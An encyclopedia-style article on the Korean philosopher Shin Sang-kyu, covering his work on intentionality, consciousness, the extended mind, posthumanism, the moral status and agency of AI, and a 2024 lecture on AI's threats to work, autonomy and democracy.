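# Shin Sang-kyu: career and work in philosophy of mind, posthumanism and AI

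## Education, appointment at Ewha, books and translations

Shin Sang-kyu (신상규), who publishes English papers as Sangkyu Shin, is a South Korean philosopher at Ewha Womans University in Seoul. Shin started in the philosophy of mind, the study of what minds are and how consciousness and thought fit into the physical world. Shin later turned to posthumanism and then to the ethics and politics of artificial intelligence. Much of this work concerns how far things outside a person's head determine what goes on in that person's mind.

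Ewha Womans University lists Shin as an associate professor in the Ewha Institute for the Humanities, the Posthuman Studies program and HOKMA College, which runs general education. The entry doesn't list degrees, a year of appointment, books or translations, and the place and date of Shin's doctorate remain unconfirmed. Shin was at the institute by the spring of 2011, when a paper with that affiliation was submitted to a Korean journal. The title slide of a 2024 lecture, *인공지능의 위협과 도전* ("The Threats and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence"), lists the same institute and an interdisciplinary program in posthuman humanities.

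### Intentionality

Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* extends it from mental states to words and pictures, which have content when people use them to convey their thoughts. Most physical things lack this property. A rock that fell from a cliff, for example, is not about the cliff. Anyone who holds that minds are part of the physical world therefore has to explain how some physical states come to be about others, without assuming meaning or understanding. Philosophers call this "naturalizing" intentionality.

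The American philosopher Fred Dretske made one of the best-known attempts to naturalize intentionality. In *지향성의 자연화에 대한 드레츠키의 시도* (English title: *Dretske and the Naturalization of Intentionality*), Shin (2005) argued that it fails.

Dretske begins with what he calls indication. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, so the rings carry information about its age whether or not anybody counts them. On this approach, a mental state gets its content in much the same way, from whatever it reliably varies with. The difficulty is explaining mistakes, which a theory of content has to allow for. Suppose a brain state occurs when its owner sees a horse, and also when the owner sees a cow on a dark night. If covariation is all there is to meaning, the state means "horse or cow in the dark", and taking the cow for a horse was not an error.

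Dretske addressed this problem with the notion of function. A fuel gauge's function is to indicate how much fuel is in the tank, and a gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents the fuel level because it fails to do this. Dretske held that brain states acquire such functions through evolution and learning.

Shin objects that function does little in this theory beyond making misrepresentation possible. To determine what a state means, Dretske has to return to covariation, which can't distinguish finely enough between possible meanings. The standard example in this literature is a frog snapping at a fly. The state in the frog's brain varies with flies, with small dark moving dots and with frog food, because around a pond these are nearly always the same things. Covariation therefore can't determine which of them the state has the function of indicating. Shin calls this the indeterminacy of representational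 meaning, finds several forms of it that Dretske can't handle, and concludes that covariation is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation.

In its place, Shin points to Ruth Millikan's teleosemantics, a theory in which biological function mainly determines content. For Millikan, roughly, a state represents whatever had to be present for the creatures using it to succeed. Frogs that snapped at dots left descendants because the dots were food. A state can represent something even if the two correlate poorly. For example, a beaver's tail-slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as the few real ones explain why beavers still dive at the sound.

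This solution makes content depend on ancestry, so an exact copy of a frog, formed by accident yesterday, would represent nothing at all. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, but it gives them little reason to return to Dretske's account, because the functions in that account also come from a history.

### Consciousness

The other early problem is why some physical states feel like anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, even after science has explained what a brain does, how it changes and how it is put together, one can still sensibly ask why it is conscious. Philosophers call felt qualities, such as the redness of red or the smell of coffee, qualia. The explanatory gap is the gap between qualia and any physical description.

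In *의식의 표상이론과 현상적 외재론* (roughly, "The Representational Theory of Consciousness and Phenomenal Externalism"), Shin (2007) examined Dretske's representational theory of consciousness. Such theories try to account for consciousness in terms of intentionality (*Representational Theories of Consciousness*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2000). According to Dretske, when someone looks at a ripe tomato, redness is a quality that the experience represents the *tomato* as having. Nothing in the head needs to be red or reddish, so he rejects the natural assumption that the experience itself has a reddish quality, which leads people to wonder how gray tissue could have one. Shin regards the resulting change of question as perhaps the theory's most important contribution. Instead of asking how a brain state can have a phenomenal property, the theory's proponents ask how a brain event can represent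 an outside object as having one, which at least looks like a question a naturalist could answer.

Shin had taken up the same question in the 2005 paper, concluding that Dretske could not explain how a brain event comes to represent one thing and not another. The theory of consciousness therefore rests on a theory of content that Shin had already rejected. A representationalist about qualia could avoid this problem by adopting Millikan's account of content instead. The hard problem is more difficult to avoid. Many states represent things without any feeling, including those of a fuel gauge and much of what goes on in a brain. Whatever distinguishes the conscious states, one can still ask why *those* feel like something, so the explanatory gap seems to remain.

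The second half of the paper's title comes from another odd consequence of Dretske's theory. Externalism about thought is the view that what a person thinks depends partly on surroundings and history, so two people alike in every physical detail could be thinking about different things. Dretske extends this to experience. Shin discusses the case of Fred and a double, Twin Fred, who look at puddles of the same shape. If the externalist is right, their experiences may differ even though their brains match perfectly. A representationalist who accepts externalism about content has little room to object, because on this theory the feel of an experience is part of its content. Many people will still take the consequence as a refutation, because they think that how things seem to someone now must depend on what that person is like now.

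### Body, tools and the extended mind

Both of these papers concern what fixes the content of a mind. By 2011 Shin was writing about where the mind itself stops.

In *Anti-brain centrism and the dilemma of functionalism* (2011), Shin examines embodied cognition, a group of approaches in which the body and its environment play an essential part in thinking. Shin contrasts them with what the paper calls a neo-Cartesian picture, which locates the mind in the brain instead of René Descartes's immaterial soul but excludes the rest of the body about as much as Descartes did. Shin also sees potential tensions among the approaches that oppose this picture, and the functionalism of the title is a likely source. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. This supports counting things beyond the brain as parts of the mind, because a notebook can do the same job as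 a memory. But it is awkward for anyone who thinks that human flesh and posture matter in their own right, since functionalism allows them to be replaced by anything that does the same job.

The notebook comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed in the 1990s that the mind can extend into the world. In their best-known example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes down addresses in a notebook and looks them up. Clark and Chalmers argued that if Otto relies on the notebook as others rely on memory, its contents count among his beliefs, even though they lie outside his skull. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa defended the common-sense reply that cognition happens in the brain and Otto is just using a helpful object that does no thinking.

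Shin (2011), in *인지의 징표와 심성의 확장* (English title: *The Mark of Cognitive and the extension of mentality*), defended the extended mind against Adams and Aizawa. The "mark" is whatever makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa held that cognition needs content of its own, while ink on paper has only the content that readers and writers give it. Whether this rules out Otto's notebook depends on how brain states get their content, which connects the dispute to Shin's earlier subject. If they get it from a history of use, as in Millikan's theory, the difference between a neuron and a page is less deep than it first appears. In Adams and Aizawa's favor, however, Otto has to read the page before it can guide him, which he does not have to do with his own neurons.

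The dispute continued after that exchange. *The Extended Mind*, a review article written twenty years after Clark and Chalmers's paper of the same name, divides the literature into three waves. The first relied on parity, the principle that a process outside the head should count as mental if it would count as mental inside it. The second stressed that tools complement the brain by doing what it does badly. The third tries to combine the extended mind with theories of the brain as a prediction machine, which the reviewer considers an uneasy fit. The subject led Shin beyond the philosophy of mind. If a tool can be part of a mind, the line between human beings and their technology needs rethinking, and in the 2024 lecture Shin still drew on Clark's idea that humans are cyborgs by nature.

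### Transhumanism, posthumanism and human nature

Two movements with similar names are concerned with that line. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body and mind. Posthumanism is a family of views that reject the idea that humans are separate from, and rank above, machines, animals and things. A transhumanist considering a brain implant will want to know how much it improves the patient's mind, while a posthumanist is more likely to see it as further evidence that person and device were never clearly separate.

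Ranisch and Sorgner (2015), in *Post- and Transhumanism*, draw a similar contrast: posthumanism reconsiders what it means to be human, while transhumanism promotes human enhancement. They treat both as responses to a crisis of humanism. *Does Post-Humanism still need ethics* (2014), an article in a Spanish bioethics journal, uses "post-humanism" for both movements but traces them to different origins. One branch comes from postmodern criticism of the Enlightenment, while the other, transhumanism, proudly inherits the Enlightenment's faith in technological progress. The article criticizes both for having vague moral aims.

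That charge does not apply to Shin's own paper of the same year, *The ethical implications of human nature and posthumanity* (2014), published in English in the journal *Metodo*. In it, Shin tests the familiar argument against enhancement that human dignity rests on human nature, so a technology that alters human nature desecrates dignity and other moral values. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama is probably the argument's most widely read defender. Shin asks what "human nature" means here and how each meaning bears on ethics.

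It can mean the conditions of practical rationality and moral agency, which are the capacities that let a creature weigh reasons and answer for what it does. Opponents of enhancement have a point here, because a drug that made people tireless but unable to deliberate would damage something morality depends on. But this objection doesn't apply to a drug that improves memory and leaves deliberation unchanged or improves it too.

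Human nature can also limit what morality may ask. Nobody has a duty to do what no human being could do, so people with altered capacities might have different duties. That could be a reason for caution, especially if only some people changed, but what people owe each other can change without morality being ruined.

The remaining sense concerns what is good *for* humans. Friendship is good for a social animal and would perhaps mean nothing to a solitary one. A change that left people unable to enjoy the goods of a human life could be a loss even if they no longer missed them. But that possible loss has to be weighed against whatever goods the changed creature gains, and the idea of human nature doesn't determine which matters more.

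Shin concludes that each of the three meanings gives partly good reasons to object to enhancement, but that none gives sufficient reason to object to it in general. This conclusion is narrower than transhumanists would want, because it removes only one blanket objection and leaves each proposal to be argued on its merits. It also does not address objections unrelated to human nature, such as the worry that only the rich will be able to afford enhancement.

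Shin's main book in this field is the Korean-language *The Future of Homo Sapiens* (호모 사피엔스의 미래), subtitled *The Posthuman and Transhumanism*. "The posthuman" usually means a being that may come after present-day humans, or that they are already becoming, and transhumanists want to speed up that change. Critical posthumanism is a critique of how humans already think of themselves, and it does not depend on such a being. Shin's 2019 paper on the moral status of AI belongs to this critical strand.

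### Posthuman studies at Ewha

Shin has also helped establish posthumanism as an academic field in Korea. The Ewha Institute for the Humanities published the proceedings of two international conferences, *Mapping Post- and Transhumanism as Fields of Discourse* and another on the future of the human and of the humanities. Shin's role in organizing them is unclear. The institute also has ties to Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a research fellow at Ewha who co-edited *Post- and Transhumanism* and teaches at John Cabot University in Rome.

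The Posthuman Studies program at Ewha Womans University extends well beyond philosophy. Its ten members include a psychologist, an environmental scientist and people from the fine arts and media divisions, as well as Shin. Shin and Hyundeuk Cheon also taught a public online course, "Posthuman Studies" (포스트휴먼 인문학), on K-MOOC, Korea's national platform for open university courses. Cheon's page *Teaching* lists the course under Cheon's years at Ewha, 2015 to 2018. Cheon, now at Seoul National University, is a philosopher of science whose interests include the philosophical issues raised by AI, according to the Center for Philosophy of Science's profile *Hyundeuk Cheon*.

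A national association then held its first conference on 19 November 2022, according to the program of the *Korea Post-Human Research Association Inaugural Conference* (2022), which Konkuk University posted. The theme was "Technology and Art in the Post-Human Era." Five research institutes, from Ewha, Konkuk, Hanyang, Sookmyung and Seoul National universities, hosted the meeting on the Ewha campus and online. The lawyer Kum-sil Kang gave the keynote. One session treated Bruno Latour, a French thinker who had died the month before, as a posthuman thinker. He had argued for decades that objects as well as people act in society. Another session moved from technology to art and included a talk on living with the bizarreness of AI. Shin moderated the opening and, at the end of the afternoon, the new association's general assembly, but gave no paper.

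## The moral status of AI: from properties to relations

In the 2014 paper on human nature, Shin asked what people would lose by changing themselves. *The Moral Standings of Artificial Intelligence and A Relational Approach* (2019), which Shin published in Korean in the journal 哲學硏究, is about robots that display emotion and the people who grow fond of them. A being has moral status if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. For example, kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, while kicking a parked car wrongs at most its owner.

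Shin starts with the experience of dealing with such a machine. Shin argues that anyone who accepts that people and machines can interact emotionally has already accepted an "alterity relation" with the machine, which means treating it as an other. The American philosopher Don Ihde used this phrase for cases in which a user encounters a device as a kind of second party, unlike a pair of glasses, which the user looks through. Shin adds that treating something as an other means giving it a certain moral status.

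That step is quick, since people swear at printers and cry over characters in novels without either gaining any moral status. The argument works better if accepting the interaction means accepting it as a real exchange with two sides. But a skeptic will then reject it and say that a lonely person talking to a robot merely has feelings about a machine. So the opening probably persuades only readers who already suspect that the interaction involves more than projection.

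### Realism and its limits

Realism about moral status is the view that a being's status depends on properties it really has. For robots, Shin takes the relevant properties to be emotion and consciousness, so a robot's moral status depends on whether it has them, whatever its owner feels. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, develops a realist position that closely ties status to the ability to experience conscious satisfaction or suffering.

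Shin calls realism the standard position but argues that it has limits and problems when applied to robots. The paper's abstract doesn't list them. Mark Coeckelbergh, the Belgian philosopher whose approach Shin recommends instead, objects in *Towards a social-relational approach* that arguments from an entity's real features invite skepticism because they require certain knowledge of those features. The explanatory gap, which lay behind Shin's early work on consciousness, gives some reason to take this objection seriously, since even a full account of what a robot does would hardly settle whether it feels.

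Realists also disagree about which property confers moral status. In *An Interest-Based Model of Moral Status* (2021), the American philosopher David DeGrazia argues that sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience, is necessary and sufficient. Sentient beings have interests because things can go well or badly for them from their own point of view. A robot with no experiences would have no interests, however well it could converse. Ladak (2023), in *What Would Qualify an Artificial Intelligence for Moral Standing?*, agrees that sentient AIs should qualify but sees a strong case for including some non-sentient ones that have preferences and goals. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), a chapter written against the relational approach, stresses rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. A capable program with no feelings might meet many of these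 criteria but would have no moral status on DeGrazia's account.

None of this shows that there is no fact to find. Doctors disagree about how to detect awareness in unresponsive patients, but they don't conclude that the patients' awareness depends on how doctors relate to them. *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021) makes roughly this argument. It grants that there are real problems in knowing the moral status of others, but finds the case for abandoning the usual conditions for status "ultimately unmotivated". The difficulty of applying the realist's test is a good reason to be cautious about robots, but a different account of what status *is* needs a further argument.

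### Relations and forms of life

In the relational approach, as Shin presents it, people construct a being's moral status through everyday experience and concrete interactions with it, before science or philosophy puts it in a category. On this view, the being's status changes as relations with it grow and a new form of life develops with them.

"Form of life" is Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared activities and reactions that give words their sense. Shin had already used it in a 2016 paper, *Autonomous Technology and Floridi's Information Ethics*, which draws on the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of hyperhistory, the stage at which societies come to depend on information technology for their welfare. Shin argued there that the digital revolution goes deeper than the economic changes called the fourth industrial revolution. It alters the whole form of life, so that many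 present concepts, and the judgments that go with them, no longer hold. If he is right, "person" and "thing" may be among those concepts, and asking which of them a robot falls under could be the wrong way to begin. The 2019 paper reads naturally as an application of this idea, though a large change in how people live doesn't by itself show that the old concepts referred to nothing.

Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, has a slightly different emphasis, focusing on the conditions that make it possible to ascribe moral status at all. The earlier paper on a social-relational approach replaces the realist's appeal to certain knowledge of a robot's real features with people's experience of those features as they appear within the relation and the social structures around it. Features still matter in Coeckelbergh's account, since a robot that seems to flinch will get different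 treatment from one that doesn't.

In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) restate the relational case for the age of AI. They describe the traditional criteria, including rationality, sentience and species membership, as human-centered and essentialist. That description is fair for species membership but odd for sentience, which Peter Singer used in the 1970s to argue that animals count morally.

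### An old woman and her doll

South Korea already has machines of the kind Shin had in mind. *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* (Jung and Kim, 2026) studies emotional language in people's interaction with one of them, a doll-shaped care robot called Hyodol. Suppose an 84-year-old widow has lived with such a doll for three years. It greets her in the morning and reminds her to take her pills. She has named it, scolds it, and puts a blanket over it at night. Her son finds this embarrassing and throws the doll away.

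On a realist view, the son has wronged his mother, perhaps badly, but he has wronged the doll only if it could feel something. If it could, he would have wronged it even if his mother had never liked it.

On the relationalist view, the doll came to have moral status by having a place in the household, which it had long before anyone asked about sensors and software. The son has ignored that place, though he may believe he is only correcting his mother's mistake. She made no mistake, because her treatment of the doll did not rest on a theory about its insides.

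A realist can accept much of what is attractive in this. DeGrazia holds that social relations can ground special obligations to beings that have moral status, but cannot give status to beings that lack it. The widow has status, and her attachment to the doll is a strong reason to leave it alone. Realists and relationalists disagree only about whether the son owes anything to the doll itself. If the widow had died and nobody else cared about the doll, a realist would have no objection to the son throwing it out, while a relationalist would have to decide whether the doll's status outlasts the relation that produced it.

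In *The Rights of Machines*, Gunkel asks how people should respond to machines that look after them, while most of the literature on care robotics asks how the machines should treat people. Jang Woonhyuk, who teaches philosophy at Dongguk University in Seoul, offers a Confucian answer, proposing that robots should be "rites-bearers" rather than rights-bearers. People and robots would then have duties that come with their roles in a community, with the aim of harmony and cooperation. This suits the widow's case rather well, because it gives the son a reason to behave decently around the doll without anyone having to claim that it has a right against him.

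### Objections and replies

The relational approach looks weakest when a being suffers and nobody relates to it. If moral status arises from relations with humans, a program that is really in pain on a server everyone has forgotten would have no moral status, which seems wrong.

Two critiques address the same weakness by focusing on human-centeredness. *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021) asks whether giving robots standing based on how humans relate to them leaves human chauvinism behind. In *Thinking unwise*, Barrow (2022) argues that it doesn't, because the relationalist always assesses each case from a human perspective. Barrow also objects that judging case by case gives too little guidance for action.

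A relationalist could reply that the theory concerns how people come to ascribe status, which is the stated focus of Coeckelbergh's 2013 paper. The forgotten program might then deserve consideration that nobody is yet in a position to give. This is sensible, but a realist could accept nearly all of it. Gunkel has another reply available, which draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. For Levinas, the other makes a claim on me before I know what sort of thing it is, so I should be open to strangers whose nature I have not established. This reply is more helpful for a robot that someone meets than for a program nobody will ever meet. Neither reply fits Shin's wording well. In the Korean abstract, people *construct* status, with the English word "construct" added in brackets, which implies that status does not exist where nobody has constructed it.

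Suppose one village treats its care robots as family and the next village scraps the same model for parts. On a constructive view, both seem to be right. Many readers could accept that about robots, but it is much harder to accept about people, since slaveholding societies also had settled everyday practices that gave some human beings a low status, and those societies were wrong. Shin's answer would presumably lie in the idea of growth, on which the end of slavery was a growth of relations and, with them, of a new form of life. But "growth" suggests improvement, and the relationalist still has to explain what makes one change an improvement and the opposite change a loss. The realist can readily answer that the slaves could suffer and reason all along.

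Some relational views avoid this problem. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues defend an African view that draws on ubuntu, the southern African idea that a person becomes a person through other people. They argue that Adam, a robot in Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* who fails to form close ties to particular people, is not a person in the African sense, although he would qualify on many Western views, including Kantian and utilitarian ones. The two traditions disagree about Adam, but whether he can form close ties is a fact about him that a community could get wrong. The drawback is that this view treats relations as something very like a property.

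The objection with the most practical weight is commercial. Companies that sell companion robots want customers to become attached to the robots. If attachment produces moral status, a company can design a robot to have it, which gives customers a reason to keep paying. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) makes a version of this objection. Developers design social AI to evoke moral responses, so those responses can't be enough to establish moral status, and relations need some further normative ground. The article also raises a concern about human beings, because some philosophers now want to base *human* moral status on relations rather than on special human capacities. If relations alone determine moral status, a machine that is better company than most people threatens the moral status of humans too.

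Coeckelbergh's formulation leaves some room for a reply, since it includes the wider social structures. The company and its sales targets belong to the widow's relation with her doll, and one could call the relation bad on that account, but this judgment needs a standard. If the relation is bad because it harms her, the judgment rests on her interests, which concedes DeGrazia's point. If the standard comes from shared practice, a company large enough to shape the practice also shapes the standard. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, find shortcomings in both the appeal to intrinsic properties and relational ethics, and propose continuity as the criterion. That would presumably exclude a week's infatuation, but a relation sustained by a paid subscription could still meet it.

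Bryson (2018), in *Patiency is not a virtue*, accepts much of what relationalists say but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Bryson also thinks nobody will discover the moral place of AI, because societies constantly remake both their artifacts and their ethics. Shin's 2024 lecture reports a related idea about whether machines think. But Bryson argues that if the matter is ours to settle, we should do so by not building machines to which we would owe anything. This is awkward for Shin, because a relationalist can describe how moral status grows, but the appeal to everyday experience doesn't settle whether anyone *should* let it grow.

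### Moral agents and moral patients

All of this concerns what people might owe to a machine, not whether a machine can answer for what it does. Philosophers call a being that can answer for its acts a moral agent, and a being to which others owe consideration a moral patient. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent. A company may be the reverse, since courts hold it liable but few people think it can suffer.

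In a survey of the field, the Japanese philosopher Inohara (2022) describes how writers first asked whether robots could bear responsibility and only later asked what people owe to robots. Shin's papers took up these questions in the same order. Shin published "Can Artificial Intelligence Be an Autonomous Moral Agent?" (인공지능은 자율적 도덕행위자일 수 있는가) in the Korean journal *Cheolhak* two years before the paper on moral status.

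The journal's next issue carried *Can Artificial Intelligence Be an Autonomous Entity?* (2017), which warns that engineers and philosophers use "autonomous" differently. An engineer may call a vacuum cleaner autonomous if it gets around the room by itself, whereas for Kant an autonomous being gives itself the law it follows. The article concludes that AI can't be autonomous in Kant's sense. It then considers a more recent account of autonomy by the American philosopher John Christman, and concludes that giving AI the core features of autonomy on that account would be wrong because of the risk. This second conclusion would stand even if engineers found a way to do it.

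Others require less for agency. Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be accountable for harm without having a mind or deserving blame. By accountable they mean that people can trace the harm to the agent and modify or remove it. Kim Nam-ho (2018), in *Artifacts and Conditions for Attribution of Responsibility*, rejects one demanding condition, associated with the American philosopher Donald Davidson, that a rational being must have a whole network of beliefs. Lee Sang-wook (2019) splits the question of AI's moral agency into an easy problem and a hard one, using driverless cars to show the difference. People can solve the easy problem by extending existing concepts, as they did when they made the corporation a legal person. Lee expects a solution to the hard problem to emerge as such solutions accumulate. Critics object that the two problems are too entangled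 for this. Lee answers that they imagine a single decision on principle, when there will be a long social process. Lee's view is much the same as Shin's idea of growing relations, applied to responsibility.

The strictest view in this dispute is Kantian. *Can Artificial Intelligence Be a Member of the Moral Community?* (2025) argues that even an AI with human-level intelligence or better should be excluded from that community. Moral norms apply only to beings with the rational capacity to act in conformity with them or against them, and the paper argues that AI lacks this capacity. We also can't regard a being as governed by norms without effective social sanctions, and it is hard to say what would punish a program that anyone can copy. The claim about capacity needs more defense than it once did. Language models can now discuss a rule, follow it and sometimes break it, so the Kantian has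 to explain why this is not acting against a norm. Perhaps the model doesn't recognize the rule as binding on it, but then the dispute is once again about the model's internal properties.

Even if the Kantian is right about membership, people might still owe AI something. Babies can't act on moral norms, and sanctions mean nothing to them, but people still have duties to them. Kim Sang-deuk (2021) criticizes three positions on the moral status of robots, including the relational one, and considers whether robots can be moral agents a key question. Moral agency may be key to some kinds of status, such as the right to make contracts, but it can hardly be the key to protection from cruelty.

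*Some Reflection on Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility* (2022) separates moral responsibility from moral consideration. It denies that AI is responsible for its acts, because humans made it and it can't act otherwise. If determinism is true, people may not be able to act otherwise either, so this is a shaky basis for distinguishing them from AI. But people still feel revulsion or anger when they see someone abuse an AI, and the paper treats that reaction as a reason to give the AI moral consideration, though a realist would first want to know whether the reaction was accurate.

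## The 2024 lecture on the threats of AI

After the 2019 paper on the obligations people might have to machines, Shin turned to what machines may do to people in his lecture "The Threats and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence". He gave it at the Global HR Forum, a conference on education and personnel held in Seoul on 30 and 31 October 2024. The forum's theme was "AX, and People", AX being Korean business shorthand for AI transformation. Shin's concerns were very different from those of another speaker, Andersen (2024), whose *AI Robotics and the Revitalization of HR* gave public employers ordinary reasons to take an interest in AI, such as a shrinking workforce and the need to cut costs.

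Shin's seventeen slides are notes, and many summarize other authors. Some views are clearly Shin's own, especially the account of human agency in the middle and the warning about corporate power near the end. On a few slides, it is hard to tell whether the view is Shin's.

### Machine intelligence

Shin begins with people who think AI is less than it seems. The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, whose views the newspaper *Hankyoreh* had reported that June, points out that ChatGPT can print a friendly greeting without being glad to see anyone, while a dog is glad and shows it without words. Chiang concludes that a program with no feelings or intentions isn't using language but doing something closer to applied statistics.

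Shin doesn't answer Chiang directly, but the next slides give reasons to distrust such verdicts. Shin notes that people today have never dealt with an intellectual equal. The last were the Neanderthals, who died out some 30,000 years ago by Shin's dating (many archaeologists now say 40,000). Since then people have been able to think of themselves as uniquely clever, and AI threatens that pride. This may explain why people want to deny that machines are intelligent, but it doesn't show that the denial is wrong.

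The "AI effect" is the suspicion that researchers call a project artificial intelligence while nobody knows how to do it, but people stop calling it intelligence once a program does it and they see how it works. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, and others complained that this led people to underrate AI's contributions. The same history can also be read more charitably. Many people had believed that playing chess well took intelligence, and a machine that won by searching millions of positions gave them reason to think they had been wrong about chess.

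Shin then cites the philosopher Jack Copeland, who holds that facts alone can't settle whether AI can think. When people apply a concept to a radically new kind of case, they can know all the relevant facts and still have to decide whether it fits. A court would face a similar decision if a constitution written before email protected the privacy of letters. The judge could know everything about how email works without that knowledge settling whether an email is a letter. The ruling needn't be arbitrary, since the judge can consider the purpose of the protection.

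Copeland's point is persuasive about the word "thinking", since people can decide to apply it to what ChatGPT does. It is much less persuasive about Chiang's example, because people can't decide whether ChatGPT is glad to see them. It also fits poorly with Shin's own early papers, which treat whether a brain state is about a fly or a dot as a matter of fact. Shin reports Copeland's point without saying how far to take it.

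Shin does seem to adopt the suggestion, put as a question, that judging intelligence by the human kind is a human-centered bias. Machine intelligence resembles ours in some ways but is fundamentally unfamiliar. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan compares it with aviation, since an airplane isn't an artificial bird and nobody faults it for not flapping its wings. But we can test flight by whether the airplane stays in the air. It is much harder to say what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent without comparing it to humans, and most of the tests in use are tasks that matter to people.

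Shin's description of AI research is now out of date. Shin describes current research as work on special-purpose intelligence, which is easier to build and more useful than general intelligence, and calls AI a superb "automatic machine". This fits a chess program, but it was already an odd description of ChatGPT in 2024, and by late 2026 the leading systems are general models. The same model can translate, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. As an agent, it can often finish a software job that would take a skilled person a day or more. Building general models also turned out to be a good way to produce special skills such as translation and programming.

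Most of the lecture holds up despite this. Shin's prediction that the distinction between human and machine intelligence may stop mattering looks more plausible than it did, and the worries about work and autonomy look more urgent. The hopeful slide that comes next holds up less well. In it, Shin presents Coeckelbergh's advice that people stop competing with machines, set common goals, and let humans and artificial agents each contribute the best they can offer. It is clear enough what is left for humans to do when a machine is special-purpose, but if the machine is general, the advice needs an explanation of what humans will contribute and for how long.

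### Cyborgs and hybrid agency

Coeckelbergh's advice assumes that technology has always been part of human life, an idea Shin supports by drawing on Andy Clark. Clark holds that technology extends the mind and body, and that merging with it is part of what makes people human. In this sense, people are already cyborgs, even without implants.

Clark and Chalmers made the argument behind this in their 1998 paper, *The Extended Mind*. They compare Otto and his notebook with Inga, who wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga surely believed the museum was there before she called it to mind, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he looked it up. They add a twin whose notebook wrongly has 51st Street. The twin is exactly like Otto from the skin inward, but he walks to the wrong street, and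 the simplest explanation is that he believes something different.

Not everything a person looks up qualifies. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and automatically trusts what he finds. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions. A phone with a chatbot does better, because it is always there and some people act on its answers without checking them. But people who check the answers aren't treating it as Otto treats his notebook, and much of what a chatbot supplies is new to the user, who can't have accepted it earlier.

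Shin then proposes that human agency, the capacity to set goals and act on them, is "hybrid agency", which Shin writes as biological agency plus technological agency. The plus sign is a little misleading, since Shin also holds that the two are entangled, so nobody could remove the technology and recover an original human. Technologies open up some goals and capacities and close off others. Word processors changed how people write, recommendation algorithms change what they notice, and Shin thinks ChatGPT may change how writers think of themselves as writers. Anyone who designs an AI system is therefore also designing how people will act and live together. Shin concludes that ethical and political intervention has to start while developers are still building the system.

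That point holds even without the extended mind. A planner who builds a road without sidewalks changes how people get about, though the road isn't part of anyone's mind. Clark and Chalmers go further and suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may in some cases matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Tearing a page out of Otto's notebook would then be more like injuring his brain than like petty theft. By the same reasoning, a company that quietly alters an assistant on which millions of people rely may be interfering with the people themselves. Shin doesn't draw this conclusion, but it would strengthen the rest of the lecture.

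### Work, autonomy and democracy

Shin cites Shannon Vallor's *The AI Mirror* (2024) to explain why the relationship between humans and technology is sometimes difficult. Vallor compares AI to a mirror because it learns from records of the past, so it reflects only what people have already done, including the errors and prejudices they are trying to leave behind. The comparison is a good description of a hiring program trained on a firm's old decisions, but it works less well for a system that proves a new theorem.

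AI is also easy to overlook because it is built into search engines and social media. Shin stresses that it only looks immaterial. It depends on mining rare metals and on hidden human labor, such as the small paid tasks that people do on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. According to Shin, training GPT-3, a 2020 model, used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and 700,000 liters of cooling water, and emitted 552 tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as 110 American cars emit in a year. That is a small number of cars, so the labor and the mining are probably better evidence of AI's material demands.

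On work, Shin draws on the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who wrote in 2021 of an "achievement gap". Machines may take over mental work in law, medicine, investment, public policy and the military. If a doctor signs off on a program's diagnosis and the patient recovers, for example, the doctor has achieved rather little. The doctor still has a job and a salary, so this loss won't appear in unemployment figures, though Shin also lists structural unemployment as a possibility.

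Danaher is more hopeful than this suggests. His book *Automation and Utopia*, which Shin also cites, argues that a good life without work is possible. At the same forum, Lee Sang-wook cited a 2024 United Nations report that advises countries to prepare for jobs to change rather than disappear. But people can keep their jobs and still lose the part of the work they were proud of, so this advice doesn't address the achievement gap.

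Shin sees a further threat in the main purpose of AI, getting machines to do the mind's work. In the long run, that could erode people's autonomy. Netflix suggesting a film or a self-driving car picking a route is not sinister alone, but Shin is concerned about the whole network of such systems, and about a society that changes its decisions and habits to suit the way algorithms work. The slide's terms for this are "algocracy", rule by algorithms, and a society with an "algorithm boss".

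Delivery couriers may already be adapting their behaviour to an app. If the app scores them on accepting the jobs it offers, they learn to take bad ones, and restaurants and customers eventually adjust to its timings too. Shin sees this kind of adaptation as a threat to human control over humanity's collective fate, and asks whether an inhuman future is coming in which efficiency overwhelms other values.

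For single decisions, one could reasonably reply that people have always lived under rules they didn't choose and couldn't follow, such as tax codes, and that an algorithm may be fairer than a tired official. The reply is weaker for the system as a whole, because citizens can vote out the government that wrote the tax code but have no similar way to reject a company's ranking formula.

Shin bases his account of AI's damage to democracy on Coeckelbergh's *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (2024). One danger is the emergence of "new Eichmanns", people who outsource their thinking to machines and might become unable to think about what they are doing. Hannah Arendt, who reported on Adolf Eichmann's trial, thought that he had this inability when he organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps.

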